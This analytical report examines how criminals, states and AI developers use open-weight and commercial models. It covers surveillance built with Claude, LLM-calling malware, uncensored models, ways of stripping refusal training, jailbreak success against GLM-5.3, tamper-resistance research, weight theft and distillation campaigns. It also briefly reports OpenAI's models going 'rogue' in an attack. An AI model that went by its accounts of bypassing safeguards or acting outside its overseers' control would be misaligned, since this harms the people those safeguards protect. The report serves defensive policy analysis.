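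In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The system can write a dossier on the user of any phone number, and it is designed to bypass the court orders that Malian law requires for some of the records it uses. Claude did the engineering, but the finished system runs on models on the agency's own computers.

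In both cases, the commercial model did difficult, one-time engineering work, while the private model was available for work with secret data. This arrangement makes sense for an agency because the provider never has to see the intercepted calls or the final list of targets. The agency's private model also doesn't have to be as good as Claude, only good enough to run the software that Claude helped build.

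None of these reports shows that an agency retrained an open-weight model for its own purposes. Running a model as its developer released it takes much less skill than retraining it, and may be all that these agencies needed. Still, the cases weaken the idea that states simply prefer commercial models, because some also run open-weight models privately. Providers learn about this private use only when a user reveals it.

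A provider that catches a group early can cut off its engineering help. If the group has already finished building, a ban may not help the people it was meant to protect. Anthropic closed the Malian consultant's account and ended that person's design work with Claude, but the surveillance system was already running without Claude.

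## When do attackers use open-weight models, and can safeguards survive in them?

An open-weight model suits an attacker who worries more about a provider's monitoring than about using a weaker tool. The attacker needs no account, and no provider can watch them or cut them off, so p in the cost model is close to zero. But they have to pay for hardware, maintain the software and do without capabilities that only the newest commercial models have.

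### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail commercial ones by finding the commercial model that scores about as well as the best open-weight one, then counting the months between their releases. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest were suited to a technically minded beginner, and the hardest usually require an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

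AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks. One network had about 20 computers and required a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and none of them had defenders trying to remove the intruder.

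CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking. Later in the year, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the next version, six to seven months behind.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Ability compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
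| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |

For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But a six-month gap may mean a much larger difference in ability after a sudden jump than when progress is slow. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

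The gap also depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) cites Z.ai's report that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But when the security company Irregular tried GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, the model completed only three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still Irregular's best result from an openly available model. GLM-5.3 seems excellent at finding flaws but much less reliable at completing an intrusion.

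Open-weight models are already good enough for some serious attacks. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits needed one click from the victim. An attacker who wants that kind of exploit gains little from a better model.

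For attackers, the gap between open-weight and commercial models is probably smaller than the gap in their scores, because commercial providers restrict their strongest models and block many hacking requests, while attackers can use everything an open-weight model can do.

### What hardware does a strong model need?

The main constraint is memory, because a computer has to hold all of a model's weights to run it at a useful speed. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. Users can compress the weights to four bits, which cuts the memory by three-quarters but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The model also needs working space for the text it is processing. If that adds 20%, then:

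memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8 × 1.2

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* puts GLM-5.3 at about 700 billion weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion for a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. The table assumes data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory that cost $30,000 each, and leaves out the rest of the server.

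| Model | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model with 8 billion weights | 19 GB | 5 GB | A good laptop |
| A medium-sized model with 32 billion weights | 77 GB | 19 GB | One high-end home graphics card |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 768 GB | 192 GB | Three chips, $90,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,680 GB | 420 GB | Six chips, $180,000 |

A patient attacker could spend much less, since a computer with enough ordinary memory can run the same model slowly. An attacker could also save money by waiting. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the general performance of frontier models within a year.

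Someone who only wants cheap answers has little reason to buy chips, because many companies host open-weight models and charge per request. At Z.ai's advertised prices, one of AISI's longest test runs on GLM-5.2 would cost about $46, so $180,000 would pay for about 3,900 of them. An attacker who buys chips is mostly paying for privacy. Renting six chips at $2.25 an hour each would cost about $10,000 a month, but their owner could cut the attacker off.

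### Who has chosen open-weight models?

Agencies in Mali and China seem to run models privately for secret work, as the previous section described. Other reports are harder to interpret. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they gave routine tasks to AI and began using it to develop malware, though the increase may have other causes too.

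DeepSeek publishes its weights but also runs its models as an online service, so attackers can use the models without hosting them privately. A Chinese group could use the online service and escape American providers' monitoring without buying any chips. DeepSeek could still read the requests, but a group that works for the Chinese state may not mind.

Criminals are showing interest as well. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking. These discussions aren't evidence of successful attacks. But forum users' main complaint about offline models was that they were slow and weak, and the newest ones are much more capable.

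### Malware that calls a model

Malware that contacts a model from inside a victim's computer shows the difference between hosted and local models. An ordinary malicious program carries its instructions, and antivirus software can recognise them. A program that gets new instructions from a model each time is harder to recognise, but it needs a way to reach the model.

PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group found in June 2025, used Gemini. One version was supposed to have Gemini rewrite the program's whole code every hour to evade antivirus software. Google found that the malware's author was still testing it. The author had switched off one self-rewriting function, and the program couldn't yet break into anything. Its API key was written into the code, so Google could stop every copy at once by disabling that key.

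Russia's APT28 used the malware PROMPTSTEAL, which Ukraine's computer emergency team calls LameHug, against real victims. The malware posed as an image generator. While the victim typed descriptions of pictures, it queried an open-weight Qwen model on Hugging Face for commands in the background and ran them without checking them.

PROMPTLOCK used a local model, so no hosting company could cut off its access. The security company ESET found it in August 2025 and reported it as ransomware that wrote its own code. Two days later, researchers at New York University published a paper describing the same program, which they had built as an academic prototype. Ciancaglini and Sancho point out that each infection meant downloading an 11-gigabyte model, while a request to a hosted model is only a few kilobytes. The download takes about 15 minutes at 100 megabits a second, and infecting a thousand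 computers would mean transferring 11 terabytes. The victim's computer would also need enough memory to run the model, and its owner might notice it slowing down.

| Malware | Where the model runs | Stage | How defenders can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Google's servers | Experimental | Google revokes the key |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Servers reached through Hugging Face | Used against Ukraine | Hugging Face cancels the access codes |
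| PROMPTLOCK | The victim's computer | Academic prototype | Security software notices the download |
| QUIETVAULT | Wherever the victim's own AI tools send requests | Used in real attacks | The victim removes the tools or their login |

QUIETVAULT steals developers' passwords and keys, then looks for more using AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, so it needs neither a large download nor a key of its own.

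An attacker could also put an open-weight model on their own server and have the malware send its requests there. No AI company could revoke access, but defenders could block or seize the server, as they do with the servers that control ordinary malware. Ciancaglini and Sancho also point out that if a hundred infected computers each ask a model for the same program, some will get code that doesn't work. An attacker with their own server could avoid this by checking the code before sending it out. For most attackers, a private model is therefore more useful on their own computer than inside their malware.

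### What do people use uncensored models for?

*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, from August 2025, is the most detailed study of uncensored models. Testing every language model on Hugging Face was impractical because there were about 700,000. At a minimum of ten minutes each, installing them all on a single computer would have taken more than 13 years.

They built a family tree instead. They collected 17,104 seemingly relevant models and 1,309 datasets used to train them, and recorded which models and datasets came from which others. They labelled 2,436 of the models as censored or uncensored by reading their descriptions, then used a neural network to label the rest based on the descriptions of each model and its relatives. For example, a model made by training an uncensored model on a dataset of harmful answers was probably uncensored too.

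The network classified 11,598 models as uncensored, and it was about 99% accurate on the labelled models. The researchers then put 55 harmful requests to 84 of the uncensored models, which answered 69% of them, compared with 23% for a group of censored models. For malware requests, the figures were 89% and 30%. The researchers used other AI models to score the answers for harmfulness, so the results show that the tested models often complied, but not that their code worked.

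The supply is less varied than the total of 11,598 suggests, because about 75% of the models were compressed copies of other uncensored models. That leaves roughly 2,950. The most popular model, with almost 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that had never had safety training. Many people who downloaded it must have had ordinary reasons. Only 413 of the models advertised hacking ability, while 3,446 advertised sexual role-play.

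The researchers found the same pattern in products built on these models. Of 52 websites that used them, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Most of the 52 also offered censored or commercial models. Another 229 GitHub projects used uncensored models, but the researchers judged only 14 to be designed for harmful purposes, none of them for hacking.

The study also covered 16,106 listings on three criminal forums, 32 of which involved uncensored models. Twenty advertised products and 12 gave advice on building one at home. That count is small, but it leaves out anyone who downloaded a model without discussing it. The study shows that uncensored models are easy to get, but contains little evidence that capable attackers rely on them.

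### Why is refusal training easy to remove?

Safety training affects when a model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Someone who has the weights can therefore undo this fairly small change in behaviour without teaching the model anything about malware, and doing so takes far less computing than the original training.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* compared altered models with their originals. Models that developers had trained on uncensored data answered 78% of harmful requests, compared with 21% for the originals. Another method, which needs no training, raised the share answered from 13% to 68%.

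Attackers may not need to alter recent open-weight models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the comparison. But government testers at AISI found much the same with other models, reporting that safeguards barely got in the way of their hacking tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got round this by trying again a few times.

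CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. It also found that GLM-5.2 might be harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, so developers can still make some difference through training. Resistance to jailbreaks could deter a casual user, but it does little against someone who can change the weights.

### Can developers make safeguards that last?

Some researchers have tried to make the knowledge itself hard to recover. One approach, called unlearning, trains a finished model to forget a dangerous subject. But the best unlearning methods have mostly suppressed the knowledge without removing it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues reversed these methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the weights.

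Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent this by simulating the attack in advance. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned copies of a model to restore its dangerous abilities, then adjusted the original so that such fine-tuning would make little progress. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

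Qi, Wei and colleagues soon tested this and a similar method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the attack, in one case just shuffling the order of the training examples, could defeat the protection. The developers had trained their models against particular attacks, but a real attacker can keep trying new ones in private for as long as they like. The provider of a commercial model can fix its safeguards when somebody breaks them, but the developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

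Filtering the training data has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text about dangerous biology from the data. They used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents and a classifier to review them. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

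The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The models held up well against as many as 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by earlier methods could withstand.

This is a big improvement, but an attacker could fine-tune a model of that size on 300 million tokens for about $30 of computing, by the formula used earlier for training costs. Most of the protection comes from the difficulty of finding that much relevant text and knowing which parts are correct. That difficulty might stop an amateur, but a state laboratory could have its own documents and experts to choose among them.

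O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could still use the missing dangerous information if someone supplied it along with a question, as a search tool might. Adding another kind of safeguard helped, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. They tested only small models, so it's unclear how well filtering would work on one the size of GLM-5.3. A larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

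### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

A developer can remove text about dangerous viruses from a model's training data without making the model much worse at most of what its customers want. Much of that text is specialised, and a model doesn't need it to write emails or fix a website. Someone planning a biological attack can't easily check a model's advice, because a mistake may only show up after weeks of laboratory work.

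Hacking relies much more on ordinary skills. To break into a computer, a model has to read code, understand networks, use standard tools and work out why something failed, just as a good programming assistant does. A developer could remove malware samples and hacking guides from the training data, but removing these ordinary skills would ruin the model as a programmer. The Firefox exploits show how closely attack and defence overlap, since GLM-5.3 built them from published security fixes.

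Models can also learn to hack by practising. According to eWeek, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and said that all the improvement came from later training. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise finding security flaws in controlled environments. A computer can check whether an attack worked, so a developer can reward success without showing the model any hacking guides. Filtering the pre-training data would not have prevented the model from learning this way.

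A developer could leave out that kind of practice. This might guard against hacking better than filtering does, because an attacker would then have to build the practice environments and pay for the training. But rivals could still include it, and customers who want secure software have good reason to ask for it. General training in programming would probably also improve a model's hacking.

### The case for releasing weights

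The properties that attract attackers to open-weight models also help many other people. AISI, which warns at length about the risks of open weights, points out that users can run these models without sending data to a provider and adapt them to particular tasks. A hospital or a ministry may want that privacy for the same practical reasons as a spy agency. Users also benefit because nobody else can change or withdraw a model they have come to depend on.

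Open weights also help defenders. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain an attack by OpenAI's models. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right. A company with good security staff may gain more from a strong open-weight model than its attackers do, while a hospital that takes months to install updates may only become easier to attack.

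Open-weight models also put price pressure on commercial providers and let people with small budgets use capable models. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 a task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Low prices matter less to an attacker who mainly wants secrecy.

Research also depends on open weights, because outsiders can examine the internals of an open-weight model but can study a commercial one only through the answers its provider allows. All the tamper-resistance work described above required access to weights, and some of AISI's own safety research requires it too.

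A developer can keep many of these benefits and still give defenders a head start. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while selected security partners tested it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use their models that are best at hacking. Two weeks is enough to find and fix some urgent flaws, but many organisations take longer to install an update. The lag between commercial and open-weight models gives defenders more time. If defenders can use a new commercial model for six months before attackers can download an equally capable one, they can find many of the same flaws first.

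### Stealing unreleased weights

An attacker who wants a frontier model and complete privacy could steal the weights from the company that trained the model. Unlike someone who steals an API key, the thief would get the model without the provider's classifiers, could train out its refusals, and could keep using it after the company discovered the theft. Weights can also leak through people with legitimate access. In 2023, Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week.

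In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. They concluded that protecting weights from the most capable states would require much stronger security than AI companies had at the time.

A model's large file size helps the defender. A model with 700 billion weights takes up 700 gigabytes at one byte per weight, which a thief could copy in about an hour and a half over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the company limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the same copy would take more than six days, giving its security staff much longer to notice. This works only if every route out has the same limit, and it doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk.

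Most criminals probably couldn't steal a very large model or afford the hardware to run it. A state could do both, and would avoid the billions of dollars that training can cost. But a stolen model loses its value as quickly as one the thief had trained, so theft makes most sense for a state that already has an operation ready to use a better model.

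## Who copies commercial models to build new ones?

A company can copy much of what a commercial model does by training its own model on the answers it gets through the API, without stealing the commercial model's weights. American providers say that several Chinese AI developers have done this on a very large scale. Unlike most attackers, these developers have research staff, chips and a product to sell.

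### How distillation works

Distillation starts with a student model that can already read and write. The developer picks a skill to improve, such as coding, and collects thousands or millions of tasks that need it. The developer then sends the tasks to the teacher model, saves the answers and filters out the bad ones, for example by running the code to see whether it works.

The developer then fine-tunes the student on what is left. The student predicts each of the teacher's answers one token at a time, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's choice more likely. The error on each token is:

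error = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher chose. If p is 10%, the error is 2.3. If training raises p to 80%, the error falls to 0.22. Over many examples, the student learns the teacher's answers and also how the teacher plans a job, uses tools and corrects its mistakes.

In the original form of distillation, the student model also learns from the probabilities that the teacher model assigned to tokens it didn't output. Customers of a commercial model usually see only the finished text, which contains less information, so they need more examples.

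A developer can also use the teacher model to grade the student model's work. The teacher scores each attempt at a task against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to repeat high-scoring behaviour. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude this way.

Distillation saves a developer mostly on post-training. The student model still needs its own broad pre-training or has to start from someone else's open-weight model.

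### When is copying unauthorised?

Much distillation is routine. AI companies distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and Google sells a distillation service to its cloud customers. DeepSeek's licence for its R1 model lets anyone train another model on R1's outputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes distillation as a cheap way to transfer skills between models with little loss of performance.

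Distillation works the same way whether or not the teacher model's owner has agreed to it. Google Threat Intelligence Group says distilling Gemini without permission breaks Google's terms of service. Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale copying without authorisation, which usually involves fraud, such as fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer can't sign up as an ordinary customer.

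### The campaigns that providers describe

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of together making over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it accused seven Chinese companies of further campaigns. The table gives Anthropic's counts, along with daily averages calculated from them because the periods differ so much.

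| Company and its models | February count | September count | Average per day | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Not named | Over 151 million, May–July 2026 | 1.6 million | Trained three versions of Qwen on Claude's reasoning and used Claude to help build its training systems |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May–July 2026 | 250,000 | Passed customers' requests to Claude and trained on some of the answers |
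| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 | Did the same with selected customers |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 | Collected Claude's reasoning and used Claude to grade and clean training data |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |
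| SenseTime | Not named | None given | Unknown | Bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | None given | Unknown | Set up a relay service through a shell company, apparently to collect exchanges |

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September total is at least 122 million higher. At the campaign's peak of nearly three million exchanges a day, the additional exchanges would take about 40 days. Alibaba may have sped up after the accusation, or Anthropic may have found activity that it had missed.

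These numbers overstate how much training data the companies got. Moonshot used some of Claude's answers to serve its customers, passing on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. But the numbers leave out records that companies bought from relay services.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence. In the February cases, it used internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports American limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation is a reason to keep them, because copying on this scale takes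 advanced chips.

Google's account from February 2026 focuses less on China and describes frequent attempts by companies and researchers around the world to copy Gemini. One campaign, which Google says it spotted as it happened, used over 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. During 2025, Google saw no direct attacks on its models by the state hacking groups it tracks, although many of those groups used Gemini for ordinary work. Google also warns that competitors could try to copy a company's specialised model, such as one for financial analysis.

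According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed Chinese companies for large-scale copying.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the accusation official. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, which Anthropic had not named. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They also said that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying the government ordered them.

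### How much did the copying help?

The accused companies have said very little, but the Chinese government has answered for them. None of the six companies replied to The Next Web, and Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it covered the June accusation. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who credits China's progress to "technological self-reliance". Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that Beijing had already accused American companies in July of training their models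 on Chinese examples.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave a more specific answer. US officials had accused Moonshot of copying several American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make its Kimi K3. Xian pointed out that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, which would have left 15 days to train a frontier model. This is a good reply to the claim about Fable, but it doesn't address Anthropic's later claim that Moonshot was collecting exchanges with the older Opus models from May.

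*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts also objected. They called the accusations "political" and "reckless", said that officials had not justified them, and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Some credited K3's performance to Moonshot's technical innovations. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former research dean at SenseTime, made a similar case for Chinese companies generally. But he is hardly independent, since Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.

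Anthropic and the US agencies have since published much more detail, so it is harder to doubt that the companies collected Claude's answers. It is still unclear how much those answers improved the companies' models. Only the accused companies could run the obvious test, which is to train the same model with and without the exchanges.

The volume of data isn't enough to answer the question either. If the average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 150 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. That is far too little to replace pre-training, but post-training needs much less data. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

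The companies' spending suggests that they also did a lot of their own work. As described earlier, most of MiniMax's and Z.ai's research computing budgets went to something other than final training runs. The US agencies complain that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out data it got through distillation, but the figure also leaves out earlier experiments, as DeepSeek said when it published the number. Calling distillation "the core" of a company's strategy therefore seems too strong for the public evidence, though it could easily have saved these developers months of work.

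### Why don't criminals do the same?

A developer can spread the cost of copying a model over its customers. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges cost five cents at the official price, the total would be about $7.6 million, or about $1.1 million through Chinese relay services, which typically charge 14% of that price. For a developer with five million users, the lower total is about 20 cents per user. For the criminal in the earlier example, who carries out 48 operations a year, it is about $22,000 per operation, not counting chips or staff.

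But a criminal would need far fewer than 151 million exchanges. Ten thousand would cost only $500 at the same price, and renting chips to fine-tune a small model on them would add very little. The bigger problem is that the finished model would have few advantages over what the criminal can already get. Someone with working access to Claude can use Claude itself, which is better than the copy. For privacy, a criminal can download GLM-5.3 for free, and Z.ai has already paid for the training.

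Small-scale distillation would make sense for an attacker who needs a private model with a skill that no open-weight model has. A state agency might be in that position. It would still need people who can choose the tasks, judge the answers and test the new model, and its advantage might last only until the next good open-weight release.

Unlike hackers, AI developers also get a steady supply of realistic tasks from their customers. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model, and then extended it, partly to collect conversations that it could replay through Claude.

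Bans also hurt a distiller less than an attacker. Each exchange is useful by itself, so a company that loses its accounts keeps the exchanges it has saved and can continue through other accounts, as Alibaba did. An attacker who loses access halfway through a break-in may lose the whole operation. In the cost model, L is therefore much smaller for the distiller. A company that can deny the accusation and keep selling its product can also survive public exposure more easily.

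Distillers can also switch quickly to new models. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Developers release new models often, and distillers can collect fresh data from them almost at once. A criminal who had just finished a private copy of an older model would have to start again to keep up.

### What happens to the safeguards?

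A student model learns only what its developer puts in the training examples. If those examples show Claude writing good code, the student gets better at code. Few of the examples will show Claude refusing to help with a weapon, and a developer who wants useful answers will probably discard any refusals. Distillation also doesn't copy the provider's classifiers.

The developer chooses which safeguards to add to its model. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to write politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer away from such subjects. Chinese developers also do some safety training against misuse, although, as described earlier, users can often get past it. These safeguards are therefore weak partly because of the developer's decisions, not only because of distillation.

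Anthropic says that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even if the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. This is plausible because a model that learns to plan long tasks and find its own mistakes should get better at most technical work, including work the original model would refuse to do.

Anthropic's September report attributes this to its own research but gives no scores, number of examples or description of the student models. It also gives no experimental evidence for its claim that Claude's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic had published somewhat more detail in August. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking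 or biology. To test its defences, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on records of Claude's real use. The defences clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.

That experiment supports part of the claim, because the defences reduced an improvement in hacking that ordinary transcripts had produced. It is weaker evidence about biology, and it measures test scores rather than success in real attacks. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that apparently harmless answers from a safeguarded frontier model could make an open-weight model better at harmful chemistry tasks.

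Most of the accused developers publish the weights of at least some models, so distillation could help criminals. If a provider refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can still get some of the abilities of that provider's model by downloading a Chinese developer's model for free.

GLM-5.3 is the most likely example. Anthropic says that before releasing the model, Z.ai built hacking exercises from public lists of security flaws and, after giving up on Fable, collected solutions from another American company's model. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's hacking ability to practice at finding flaws. Both accounts could be true, since a developer can train a model on another model's solutions and then let it practise. Nobody has shown how much of that ability came from either method.

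The known attacks also don't show that copied abilities have made a difference. APT28's malware used a Qwen model, but it did so before the Alibaba campaigns that Anthropic describes, and it needed only simple commands that many models could have written. The risk from distilled open-weight models is real but still mostly a prediction.

### Small image and voice models

People do make custom image and voice models, and they can do it cheaply at home. A text model has to be broadly capable to help with a break-in, but an image model may only have to reproduce one person's face. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra numbers, is well suited to such a narrow job.

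*Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 study by Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, found nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable image models that people had adapted to depict identifiable individuals. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. Making one could take as few as 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a high-end home computer has. The subjects ranged from celebrities to people with small social media followings. The download counts don't show how people used the models, and some uses may have been harmless, but the researchers found that many of the models were meant for making sexual images without consent.

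People who produce child sexual abuse imagery tailor models too. In 2024, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, reported that one forum user had shared links to models fine-tuned on 128 named victims. Under the cost model, these offenders want their own models because F is close to zero, no mainstream provider will knowingly serve them, and L includes a prison sentence. Running a model on a home computer avoids the provider altogether, and once one person has made a model, others can use it without training their own.

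Fraudsters have less reason to customize a voice model, because many voice-cloning services can imitate a speaker from a short recording without further training by the user. When Consumer Reports examined six of these products in 2025, four had no effective check that the speaker had agreed. Reports of voice fraud seldom specify whether the criminals used such a service or a custom model.

Large frauds may also rely on ready-made models for pictures and text. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps with over 4,700 fake personas, which chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks in April 2026. The studio used Claude for the conversations, an image-editing model for the profile pictures and a smaller model to suggest replies for its workers. It paid real people to do what the software couldn't do convincingly, such as live video calls.

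## What can a provider stop at the point of access?

The dating-app studio ran its fake personas on Claude, so Anthropic could cut it off. But Anthropic couldn't have recognised the fraud from any one conversation, because the studio's standing instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app. Nearly all of the studio's accounts came through Chinese relay networks, and Anthropic often catches such accounts through its general account-abuse checks.

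Providers have seven main measures at the point of access, and each relies on different information.

| Measure | What the provider observes | Cost to the attacker | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment checks | Documents, cards, phone numbers, location | False details or someone else's account | Lost privacy; exclusion of people who can't pass |
| Refusals | The conversation so far | Rewording the request | Some refusals of legitimate requests |
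| Classifiers | Each request and answer | Rewording, splitting the job or using a weaker model | False alarms, especially in security and biology |
| Monitoring across sessions | Weeks of stored requests | Slower work and more accounts | Storage of confidential data |
| Linking accounts | Shared addresses, payments and habits | Separate arrangements for each account | Suspicion of people who share a network with an attacker |
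| Bans | Evidence from the other measures | A new account and interrupted work | Sudden loss of a working tool |
| Trusted access | The user's institution and purpose | Deceiving or robbing a verified user | Exclusion of people without the right institution |

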